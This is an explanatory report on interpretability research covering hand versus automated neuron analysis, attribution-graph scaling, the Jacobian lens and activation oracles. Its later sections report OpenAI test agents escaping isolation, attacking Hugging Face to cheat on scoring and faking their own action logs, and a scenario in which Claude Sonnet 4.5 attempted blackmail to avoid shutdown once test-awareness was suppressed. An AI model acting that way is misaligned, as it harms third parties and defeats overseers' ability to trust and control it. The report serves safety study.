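inneratom-ai also found that part of the tidiness may come from the way mixture-of-experts models sort tokens. If one of the small networks in such a model receives mostly computer code, its neurons will seem to specialise in code partly because they rarely see anything else. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the model's own sorting. It has not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, where the sorting depends much less on what the token is.

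These measurements concern how many neurons matter and how selective they are, but they don't test whether 90 per cent have one main job. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test that.

Linsefors (2026) takes a position between Cammarata and his critics. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* argues that networks probably pack features together in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in MLP neurons, because packing them everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers would still need other tools to read the vectors that pass between layers.

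### Discoveries that nobody had put on a list

Other discoveries made by visual inspection had stronger evidence from the start. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the written word "spider". The researchers found it by studying feature visualisations and the pictures that activated each neuron.

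An automated method for labelling image neurons, Network Dissection, had existed since 2017. It compared each neuron with a fixed set of visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours, and chose the best match. It could have labelled the neuron "spider" at best, because no such set had an entry for an idea that appears as an animal, a costume and a word.

The discovery also led to a prediction that a written label might fool the model if written words activated the same neurons as the things they named. When the researchers attached a piece of paper with "iPod" on it to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with more than 99 per cent confidence. This is much better evidence than a persuasive set of pictures, because the prediction could easily have failed. The Activation Atlas describes a similar test, in which adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed its classification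 to great white shark.

*Zoom In*, the article with the cat-and-car neuron, also described neurons that respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. They probably help find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Few people would have thought to put this pattern on a list of concepts either.

In these cases, people found things that the automated methods of the time were not built to find. Current methods might find them too. A language model, for example, isn't restricted to a list and could probably describe the spider neuron correctly. The cases also don't show how often people's hunches were wrong, because most failed hunches never appear in a paper.

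### Patterns that come from the sample

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues set out to show how looking at a neuron's top examples can mislead. For each neuron they studied in BERT, an influential language model from 2018, they collected the sentences that activated it most and looked for what those sentences had in common. The neurons often seemed to have clear, simple meanings. But when the sentences came from a different collection of text, the same neuron could seem to have a different, equally clear meaning.

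The same thing happened with directions that combined many neurons, so switching from neurons to features would not by itself solve the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave two reasons. Any collection of text covers only a narrow slice of English. BERT's internal representations of text also tend to cluster, so the sentences furthest in a given direction may be close neighbours and look alike whatever the direction represents.

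Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to dates and song titles. Its ten strongest passages might all contain dates in an archive of history articles, and song titles in a music magazine. Two analysts who each studied one of these sources would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds only to dates or only to song titles, with all ten of their examples supporting the mistake.

Shone and Dunlap list this result among the reasons that researchers turned away from neurons. But the illusion affects language models just as much as people. An explainer that reads the strongest passages from one collection will write the same incomplete label, and a judge that tests the label on the same collection will give it a good score. Comparing several collections would expose the mistake. A program can do that for every neuron in a network with little extra effort, while a person has to repeat the reading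 for each collection.

### Counting the false insights

The three visual analytics experiments discussed earlier counted or compared people's findings, but measuring how many were false requires data with a known answer. For *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), Emanuel Zgraggen, Zheguang Zhao, Robert Zeleznik and Tim Kraska generated artificial datasets, so they knew which relationships were real and which were accidents of the sample. Twenty-eight people explored the data with an interactive tool, and more than 60 per cent of the insights they reported were false.

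The title refers to a familiar problem in statistics. If nothing real is going on, and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of producing a convincing pattern by accident, the chance of at least one false pattern in *m* independent comparisons is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

If there are no real effects, 20 independent comparisons at a 5 per cent significance threshold have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. In a conventional experiment, researchers can count their tests and demand stronger evidence when there are many. A person exploring charts makes a comparison at every glance, including those that reveal nothing interesting, and usually keeps no record of them.

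Zgraggen and colleagues found that a statistical correction worked about as well as checking the insights on new data, as long as the correction accounted for all these comparisons. For a neural network, checking on new data is easier than correcting, because an analyst can give the network new text in seconds, while biologists may have to run another experiment to get more measurements. Someone who notices a pattern in one set of passages can write down what it predicts and test that on another set.

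The 60 per cent figure itself doesn't carry over to neural networks. The study's participants weren't interpretability researchers, who might be more cautious, and they were looking for relationships in noisy samples, while a network gives the same activation every time it processes the same passage under the same conditions. But the passages are still a sample, and someone who browses 500 feature pages for something striking makes hundreds of comparisons before choosing one to report.

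Automated methods have the same statistical problem. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe how neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues see the plausible features that sparse autoencoders find in random networks as the same kind of error, and list several other interpretability methods prone to it. They want researchers to state how uncertain an explanation is and test it against specific alternatives.

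They also mention a study in which research groups analysed the same brain data to answer the same question and got different results. Interpretability would benefit from a similar study, since its best evidence on hand scoring comes from a single rater.

### What each side tends to miss

An automated pipeline misses whatever its designers left out of its input. The Titanic tool was not given the next word, and many labelling methods ignore the weaker activations and the neuron's effect on the output. Each omission affects every unit, so a person may need only a few examples to spot it. It is also fairly cheap to fix, because new descriptions cost a few cents per neuron.

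People are better placed than pipelines to notice that a tool is designed to answer the wrong question, because they can look at something the tool doesn't display. But they read few examples, mostly strong ones, and can only test the inputs that occur to them. They can also become attached to an explanation. Their mistakes are harder to correct than a pipeline's, because other researchers cite the explanation and build on it, and there is no program to rerun. Automated experiments sometimes expose these mistakes. For example, an agent's experiments cast doubt on the "previous-token" label that researchers had given to a head in Pythia-160M.

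This division is a reasonable reading of the cases, but no large controlled comparison appears to have tested it. The comparisons of MAIA and Transluce's explainer with experts were small. In both, the researchers had already chosen the neurons and tested who could describe them better, so the results don't show who would notice that something in the network deserved attention.

In a better experiment, researchers would plant a variety of oddities in a network and give people and agents the same number of hours to find them. The researchers would count false reports as well as discoveries, since someone could find every oddity by reporting everything. This would still be a limited test of human curiosity, because they would have thought of every oddity beforehand.

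## Where does interactive exploration stop being feasible as models grow?

No particular number of parameters puts a network beyond hand exploration. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can swap one activation in a trillion-parameter model much as they would in GPT-2. But as models have grown, they have also come to read and write far longer texts, experiments on them cost more, and most developers of frontier models don't release the weights. Money or better software can ease some of these problems, but access depends on the developer's permission.

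### Are the parts of larger models harder to read?

Hand exploration would fail, however good the tools, if neurons and features became unreadable as networks grew. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether size affects readability in nine image models, the largest with 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. They chose units at random and recruited more than 1,900 people online. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. They collected over 130,000 answers on 767 units, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

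When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. They were right slightly less often for the newest designs than for the oldest network, GoogLeNet, which Cammarata calls InceptionV1. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made no practical difference.

That 80 per cent came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. People did much worse when the researchers used a slightly less extreme pair, from around the 99th percentile of activation, and little better than chance with computer-generated examples. They had evidently learned to recognise little beyond a unit's extremes. Goodfire's researchers later found that neurons in Qwen have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range. If the same is true of image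 models, the activations people struggled with are among the influential ones.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people could also pass this test by elimination. They replaced the nine strongest examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60 per cent for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for another model, ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had looked slightly easier to understand in the original study, where it scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80, but ViT-B/32 looks easier when those scores are measured from the new baselines.

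Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test with no wrong option to eliminate. Participants studied an autoencoder feature and then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance, an older type of classifier scored 86. Four general-purpose models of the same size, including CLIP, scored between 71 and 80. How tightly a model's features concentrated on one part of the image predicted its score, while its performance on vision tasks did not, although six models are very few for such a comparison. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score in the clicking test.

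Features can therefore become harder to read without the model getting any bigger, which suggests that training matters more than size. This is consistent with Cammarata's finding that his image networks were readable at every size. He also claims similar results for language models with trillions of parameters, such as the open model Kimi K3, but the evidence for these is much weaker. As Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Cammarata describes his only graph of a trillion-parameter model as "a hand-picked slice" and says that full audits at this scale haven't begun.

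Cammarata's percentages are also judgements about how many functions a neuron seems to have, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict what a unit would do. A prediction test on neurons from Kimi K3 would be more convincing, and it needn't be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost $25,000, or about $3.60 each. At that price, testing every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $1.6 million, but a sample is enough to compare models. Colin and colleagues compared six models by paying about 440 people $2.95 each, or $1,300 in total.

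### How a graph grows with the text

The length of the text is a more definite obstacle. An attribution graph starts with a node for every active feature at every layer and token. If *k* features are active at each layer and token, and the model has *L* layers and reads *T* tokens, then before pruning

nodes = *k* × *L* × *T*

The table uses invented but reasonable numbers, with *k* = 10 and *L* = 60.

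| Text | Tokens | Nodes before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 30 | 18,000 |
| Answer of about a page | 500 | 300,000 |
| Long piece of reasoning | 100,000 | 60 million |
| Long agent transcript | 2 million | 1.2 billion |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement model averaged about 235 active features per token across all its layers, compared with 600 in this example. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the graph explaining a single output token would still have about 23.5 million nodes. The number of possible edges grows faster than the number of nodes, because a node can influence nodes at its own token and at later ones. Going from 30 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the nodes by about 3,300 and the possible edges by about 11 million.

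METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes about 1,300 agent transcripts in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of them millions of tokens long. Two million tokens are roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read as ordinary prose at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them once would take one person 65 years of full-time work.

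One way to slow this growth is to use units larger than tokens. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B over each turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. The conversations came from a public collection of people's chats with older chatbots. Each turn then has a fixed number of features, however long it is. At four layers, a 10-turn conversation of 250 tokens produces about 5,000 nodes with 128 features per turn, compared with 128,000 nodes with 128 features per token.

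Averaging keeps whatever persists through a whole turn. In one example, a chatbot said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. The ordinary features were for digits and numerical reasoning, but not for the mistake.

The researchers also traced a 14-turn conversation in which the chatbot first refused a request, then complied, and finally wrote repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. From these they built a small diagram by hand. It linked the repetitive text back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and that feature back to others for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. When they tried this with ordinary features, the links led back to chemical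 compounds and JSON, a data format.

This is one conversation, and its diagram is only a plausible account of how Qwen processed it. Because another chatbot wrote the replies, the diagram can't show why that chatbot broke down. In tests on 300 other conversations, Der and colleagues found that the graphs predicted the effects of altering features less well as conversations got longer. They also found that the averaged features were less useful for telling texts apart than the most strongly activated ordinary features. A language model picked the right text from a group that included nine random ones 74 per cent of the time using the averaged features, and 95 per cent of the time using the ordinary ones.

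The lost detail could be what an investigator needs. Suppose an agent writes 3,000 tokens in a turn, and a feature for deception has an activation of 30 on only three of them. Its average over the turn is 0.03, which is easy to miss.

Another approach is to trace only part of the text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes building a separate graph for each step of a model's reasoning, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes tracing selected tokens and combining the results by sentence. Both methods keep each graph small. But at two hours per graph, an answer with 1,000 steps would take a person a year of full-time work, so a person or program has to decide which steps matter.

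### What a person can take in on a screen

A pruned graph can still be too complicated to follow. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 22 people with a background in computer science 42 network diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes and asked for the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes. In diagrams with six edges per node, participants failed more than half the time once there were 50 nodes. With two edges per node, they failed that often only above 100 nodes. Signs of mental effort, including brain activity, increased with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because people had given up.

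By this standard, attribution graphs are very hard to read. The acronym graph described earlier had 55 nodes at the default level of pruning and 236 at the lightest. Der and colleagues' pruned graph had about 85 edges per node. An unpruned graph of 60 million nodes would not fit on the experiment's screen, which had about 2.1 million pixels.

Finding the shortest path is harder than most of what an analyst does with an attribution graph, though, and the participants couldn't highlight a node's neighbours by pointing at it. Graph explorers such as Neuronpedia's list the strongest inputs to the node a user clicks, so users don't have to trace edges by eye. It is uncertain how much this helps. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 152 experiments on reading network diagrams. Three quarters used at most 100 nodes and 200 edges, and the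 others tested interactive tools that showed only a small part of the network at a time.

Bigger screens help with some tasks. The same review describes an experiment in which people worked with 20 times as much data on a display with 16 times as many pixels. They took three times as long, but their accuracy fell only from 95 to 92 per cent. They were finding and comparing values, though, which is simpler than following connections.

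An analyst who works through a graph one click at a time can also miss the combined effect of many weak edges. Suppose the strongest edge into a node has a value of 2, and 300 others have a value of 0.01 each. The weak edges contribute 3 in total, more than the strong one, but a list of the top ten inputs would include only nine of the weak ones, so the strong edge would appear to contribute more. Software can display the weak edges' total, but the analyst would still need some way to group them to understand what they do together.

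### What the computing costs

Most current tools rely on features from an autoencoder or transcoder, which has to be trained first. To train Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15 per cent of the computing power that went into training Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 22.5 million gigabytes of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers all the Gemma 3 models up to the largest at 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 million gigabytes, nearly five times as much, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

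It is easy to see where the storage goes. Saving one activation vector per layer for each token takes

bytes per token = layers × numbers per vector × bytes per number

Storing one activation vector per layer for a model with 60 layers, 10,000 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number would take 1.2 million bytes per token. A transcript of 100,000 tokens would take 120 gigabytes. Eight billion tokens, the number Bricken and colleagues used for their single-layer model, would take 9.6 million gigabytes. Researchers can save space by discarding activations and recalculating them when needed, but this requires more computation.

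These costs are mostly one-off, and after a public release nobody else has to pay them. But someone has to want to build the next set of tools. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had made fundamental research on tools like autoencoders a lower priority. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 100 times the size of the largest Gemma 3 model.

Researchers could avoid training a second network by studying neurons directly, as Cammarata recommends, but this makes the graphs much bigger. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly intact. At that rate, a 30-token prompt would involve about 8.6 million neurons, though far fewer may matter for any particular behaviour.

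Once the features exist, a single experiment on a short prompt takes little compute. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 27 billion parameters and a 30-token prompt, that is about 1.6 trillion operations, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. A 100,000-token prompt takes at least 5.4 quadrillion operations, or several seconds on one high-end processor. In Liu and Heer's experiment, a half-second delay was enough to make people explore less.

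Systematic patching takes far more compute. In a model with 60 layers, swapping the activation at each layer and token of a 30-token prompt in turn takes 1,800 runs, which process 54,000 tokens. For a text of 100,000 tokens, it takes 6 million runs and 600 billion tokens, as much text as developers use to train some language models. Reusing calculations that a swap can't affect would save about three quarters of this work. Researchers would need less compute if they used gradients to estimate the effects of all the swaps at once, then ran the exact test only on the most promising ones.

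Very large models are also difficult to load. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before any experiment started. Anyone may download the model, but few people have that much hardware.

Hosted services let several users share the expense. Neuronpedia does this for attribution graphs of much smaller models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research project based at Northeastern University, was set up to let researchers run experiments on larger open models remotely. Users of such services don't need to own the hardware, but they may still have to wait for results.

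### Who can open the model

When a developer keeps the weights private, an outsider can't solve the problem by buying more hardware. METR's investigation shows how much outsiders can still learn, and how hard it is to do so.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the tasks were scored, so that they could cheat. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

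The investigators couldn't query the model behind about 95 per cent of these agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype never intended for release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had to work from the transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files.

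METR had too much to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents wrote over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also thought that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

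The transcripts were not completely reliable, because agents had faked some of the records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of them. METR found only small trials of this technique but couldn't rule out more successful attempts. Evidence from inside the model would have been a useful check because it doesn't depend on what an agent writes.

Henry notes that METR's report never mentions activations or interpretability, and argues that a failure to examine the model's internals doesn't show that they can't be understood. That is fair, since OpenAI could have allowed access. But the weights alone would not have let three people trace 1,300 long transcripts in six days. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models, complicated environments, agents and long chains of reasoning. With the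 weights, the investigators could instead have chosen a few important moments, such as an agent's decision to join the attack, and tested which activations changed that decision.

Anthropic has done something similar with one of its own frontier models, according to Henry's account of the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never took the harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but its responses mentioned that the scenario might be a test in more than 80 per cent of them. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, some of them by comparing sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" with versions that used "real" instead. When they suppressed these directions, the model's responses mentioned a possible test less often. Suppressing some of the directions also led the model to take the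 harmful action up to 8 or 9 per cent of the time. Suppressing random directions had neither effect.

Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, so the result isn't evidence of scheming. It does show that researchers can run a useful experiment on the internals of a large model. They had a specific question and a few directions to test, so they needed the model's weights but not a complete graph.

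An outsider can instead study a smaller open model running on the same text, which Henry calls a partial answer. The smaller model may react differently, and a feature found in it may have no counterpart in the larger one, because different models may represent information differently. If the question is only what causes a behaviour, editing the prompts given to the closed model may work better, provided the developer still allows people to use the model.

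| Limit | Where researchers have met it | How firm it is | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of units | No clear limit from size; image models of the same size differ by up to 15 points | Partly removable, since training affects it | Better examples; training that favours readable features |
| Length of text | A 14-turn conversation, which Der and colleagues traced by averaging over turns | Hard for a complete graph of a long text; removable for short passages | Averaging over turns; tracing selected steps |
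| Reading a diagram | About 50 nodes if it is dense, or 100 if it is sparse | Hard for a single view | Pruning, grouping and showing one part at a time |
| Training features | 110 million gigabytes of storage for models of up to 27 billion parameters | Costly | Public releases; studying neurons directly |
| Running experiments | Kimi K3, whose weights fill dozens of processors | Costly, especially for long texts | Gradient estimates; hosted services |
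| Access to weights | The Hugging Face investigation, and most frontier models | Removable, but only by the developer | Working inside the company; smaller open models; editing prompts |

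## How do researchers now divide the work between people and machines?

The three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face left most of the reading to agents because they had six days and more than a thousand long transcripts to read. Researchers with more time and access to the weights also give machines some of the work, but they have more choice about which parts to do themselves. Some use a program to narrow down the possibilities and then read what is left. Others think of an idea and have an agent test it, or ask a second model what the activations of the model they are studying contain.

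### Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In Anthropic's first study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, the model sometimes took harmful actions once the researchers suppressed its recognition of a test. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, admiringly called the suppression method "incredibly stupid". The researchers only had to subtract the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one saying it was in a test and the other saying it was talking to a real user. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda and seven colleagues, features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this single pair of prompts.

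Someone has to know which concept to look for before they can write such a pair. In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of the same model, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that started from a list of candidate concepts instead. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

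### How the Jacobian lens turns a layer into words

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in that layer's vector *h* at one token would change the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, *J*:

*J* = average of (change in final vector ÷ change in *h*)

To read an activation, a program multiplies it by *J*, rescales the result, and applies *W*, the matrix that the model itself uses to score words:

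scores = *W* × rescaled(*J* *h*)

Averaging removes effects specific to one text. In an invented example, a small change in some direction raises the score of "fake" by 3, 1 and 2 in three prompts, and changes the score of "the" by 4, −5 and 1. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "fake". The older logit lens leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly to the middle layer. This assumes that every layer represents information in the same way, which is why its readings from early layers are often unintelligible.

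The researchers read the results in an interactive viewer, which shows the top word for each token and layer in a grid. A user can open the full list of words for any token or layer, or pin a word and follow its rank through the text. In one example, the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model simply counted, but the viewer showed "halfway" and "done" in its middle layers, words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

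Neuronpedia hosts readings from open models, so people outside Anthropic can try this too. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a word in the reading as being on the model's mind, even if it isn't in the model's output. mischief's *the logit lens zoo* (2026), a guide to the many lenses now available, more cautiously describes their output as "somewhat human-interpretable, maybe causally relevant".

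### From thousands of words to 28

In the Sonnet 4.5 study, the researchers applied the lens to a scenario in which the model is an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

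The lens ranked the model's whole vocabulary at each token and layer in six versions of the scenario. The researchers considered only words that reached the top 20 somewhere, so they would have missed any relevant word that always ranked lower. From the words that remained, they chose 28 that they thought clearly expressed recognition that the situation was artificial, including "mock", "benchmark" and fragments such as "hypoth". The program thus produced a list short enough for people to read, and people decided which words belonged together.

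The researchers then removed the 28 directions from the layers where the lens gave coherent readings. They ran each version of the scenario 30 times with this change and 30 times without it.

| | Unaltered model | With the 28 directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the change had no effect on blackmail, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the altered runs would be less than 1 in 8,000. So the model probably behaved well partly because it recognised the test. That wasn't the only reason, because in the large majority of the altered runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

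It is harder to be sure that the change affected only what the researchers intended, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls a core difficulty of such work. Words like "testing" and "experiment" have ordinary uses, so removing their directions everywhere could disturb other reasoning. In Anthropic's earlier study of Sonnet 4.5, suppressing random directions didn't produce the harmful behaviour, which makes general damage a less likely explanation for this result too.

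Shone and Dunlap instead filtered neurons by comparing each one in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, to find those behind the behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. The neurons they found helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. This method requires the original model, which a developer normally has but an outsider may not.

### What the lens misses

Each of the lens's directions stands for a single token, but many concepts take several tokens to write. If a model is considering insider trading, the lens might show only "trading" or "secret". The researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

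A more serious limitation for safety work is that some of the model's processing doesn't pass through these directions. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with harder reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that misbehaviour might also bypass the directions if the model has practised it enough. If so, the lens is least likely to show routine misconduct, and finding no misconduct with it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

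Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, an informal report on work in progress, explain that some of the noise arises because the lens gives every token position equal weight when averaging its measurements, although some positions produce very noisy results. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster and learns how to combine the matrices, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. The new lens was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and Neuronpedia has a public demo of it on the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

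The J++ lens also removes words that its developers consider spurious. This makes the lists easier to read, but it adds another filter between the model and the reader, which could remove strange words that are interesting.

### One person's ideas and an agent's experiments

The lens also led to a project in which an agent did most of the work on a person's question. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes reading Anthropic's paper and wondering how the same directions would behave in other models. Elie discussed this with Anthropic's model Fable, which suggested further experiments and ran them almost autonomously on a computing cluster.

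The six experiments covered questions such as how far ahead in a text the directions influence the output, when they form during training, and whether they can be transplanted from one model to another. Fable also wrote most of the article. Elie spent some time understanding the results and discussing the design and charts with Fable. Elie says that without an agent, there would have been no time to run the experiments, and even the thought of doing them would not have come up.

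Elie also admits to not being an expert, and warns that the design probably won't make complete sense to one. According to the article, every number was recalculated from the saved results. This protects against copying mistakes and invented figures, but an expert would still have to check whether the experiment was well designed. Elie recommends that readers look at the charts and ask their own agents to explain them. If all readers do this, an expert may never check the design.

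This arrangement suits questions that a person can state in a sentence but would need weeks to answer. It lets someone test a hunch on ten models instead of one, which remedies the small samples that mislead people exploring by hand. But if the agent also proposes the questions and writes up the answers, the person can easily end up approving work that nobody has examined closely.

### Questions to an activation oracle

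Unlike a list of words, an activation oracle answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues made one by taking a copy of the model they wanted to study and training it to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and then a question, such as whether a film review is positive.

Early in the oracle's own processing, a program adds each activation *v* to the vector *h* at its placeholder:

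*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* ÷ |*v*|

The bars mean the length of a vector. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, the program shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it. This lets the oracle accept vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two activations.

The training used about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the oracle receives activations from a conversation in which a chatbot is following instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and answers questions about the chatbot's tone or rules. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. The third task can use any text because it needs no labels. Training took only 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with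 70 billion.

An oracle can give a correct answer without revealing anything about how the model understood a text. For example, an oracle that receives activations from the sentence "I hated this film" may reconstruct the sentence and then judge it as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. It makes oracles look more informative than they are, since someone who has the prompt can already read the sentence.

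Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on invented biographies of 100 people. They gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food. The answer wasn't in the text, so the oracle could get it only from the activations or by guessing. It was right about 14 per cent of the time on the open models, where a version without the training was right about 5 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It could evidently find information that the text didn't contain, but it was usually wrong. Some of the errors may come from the models themselves, which answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

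In another test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations and those of a copy trained on bad advice. An auditing agent that read the oracle's answers could usually identify the subject of the training, such as risky finance, but not tell that something was wrong with the model. Most of the trained copies behaved well on other subjects, so there may have been little else to find.

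*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of the oracles' unreliability to how they are trained. It finds faults in the training conversations and in the task of predicting nearby text, and recommends better conversations, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers and tokens at once. It also says that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate. As described earlier, agents did not benefit from oracles when predicting ordinary behaviour, which is another reason for caution.

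The Jacobian lens has an advantage over an oracle because it is a fixed calculation that anyone with the weights can repeat, with no second model that might invent an explanation. But a person has to interpret the output, and can also misread it.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

Both companies' interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. At Google DeepMind, Nanda and his colleagues call their new approach "pragmatic interpretability". They choose a safety problem and then a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that should show whether they are making progress. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated ones only if those fail.

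The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team spent the first half of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, and Nanda says he didn't learn much from it. The researchers learned more by testing autoencoders on specific tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

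That leaves hand exploration a limited role. Nanda says his team looked through the transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning and found a lot of strange behaviour. The team aims to stop browsing after about two weeks and look for an objective task that can confirm what it found. If there is none, the researchers try something else.

Some people doubt that this is good for science. One commenter under the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned theirs around practical benefits. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if every method has to beat simple methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever improved the score, whether or not anyone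 understands the model better. The DeepMind researchers answer that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model acts deceptively should be able to predict a small change to the prompt that will stop the deception.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on breaking models down into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

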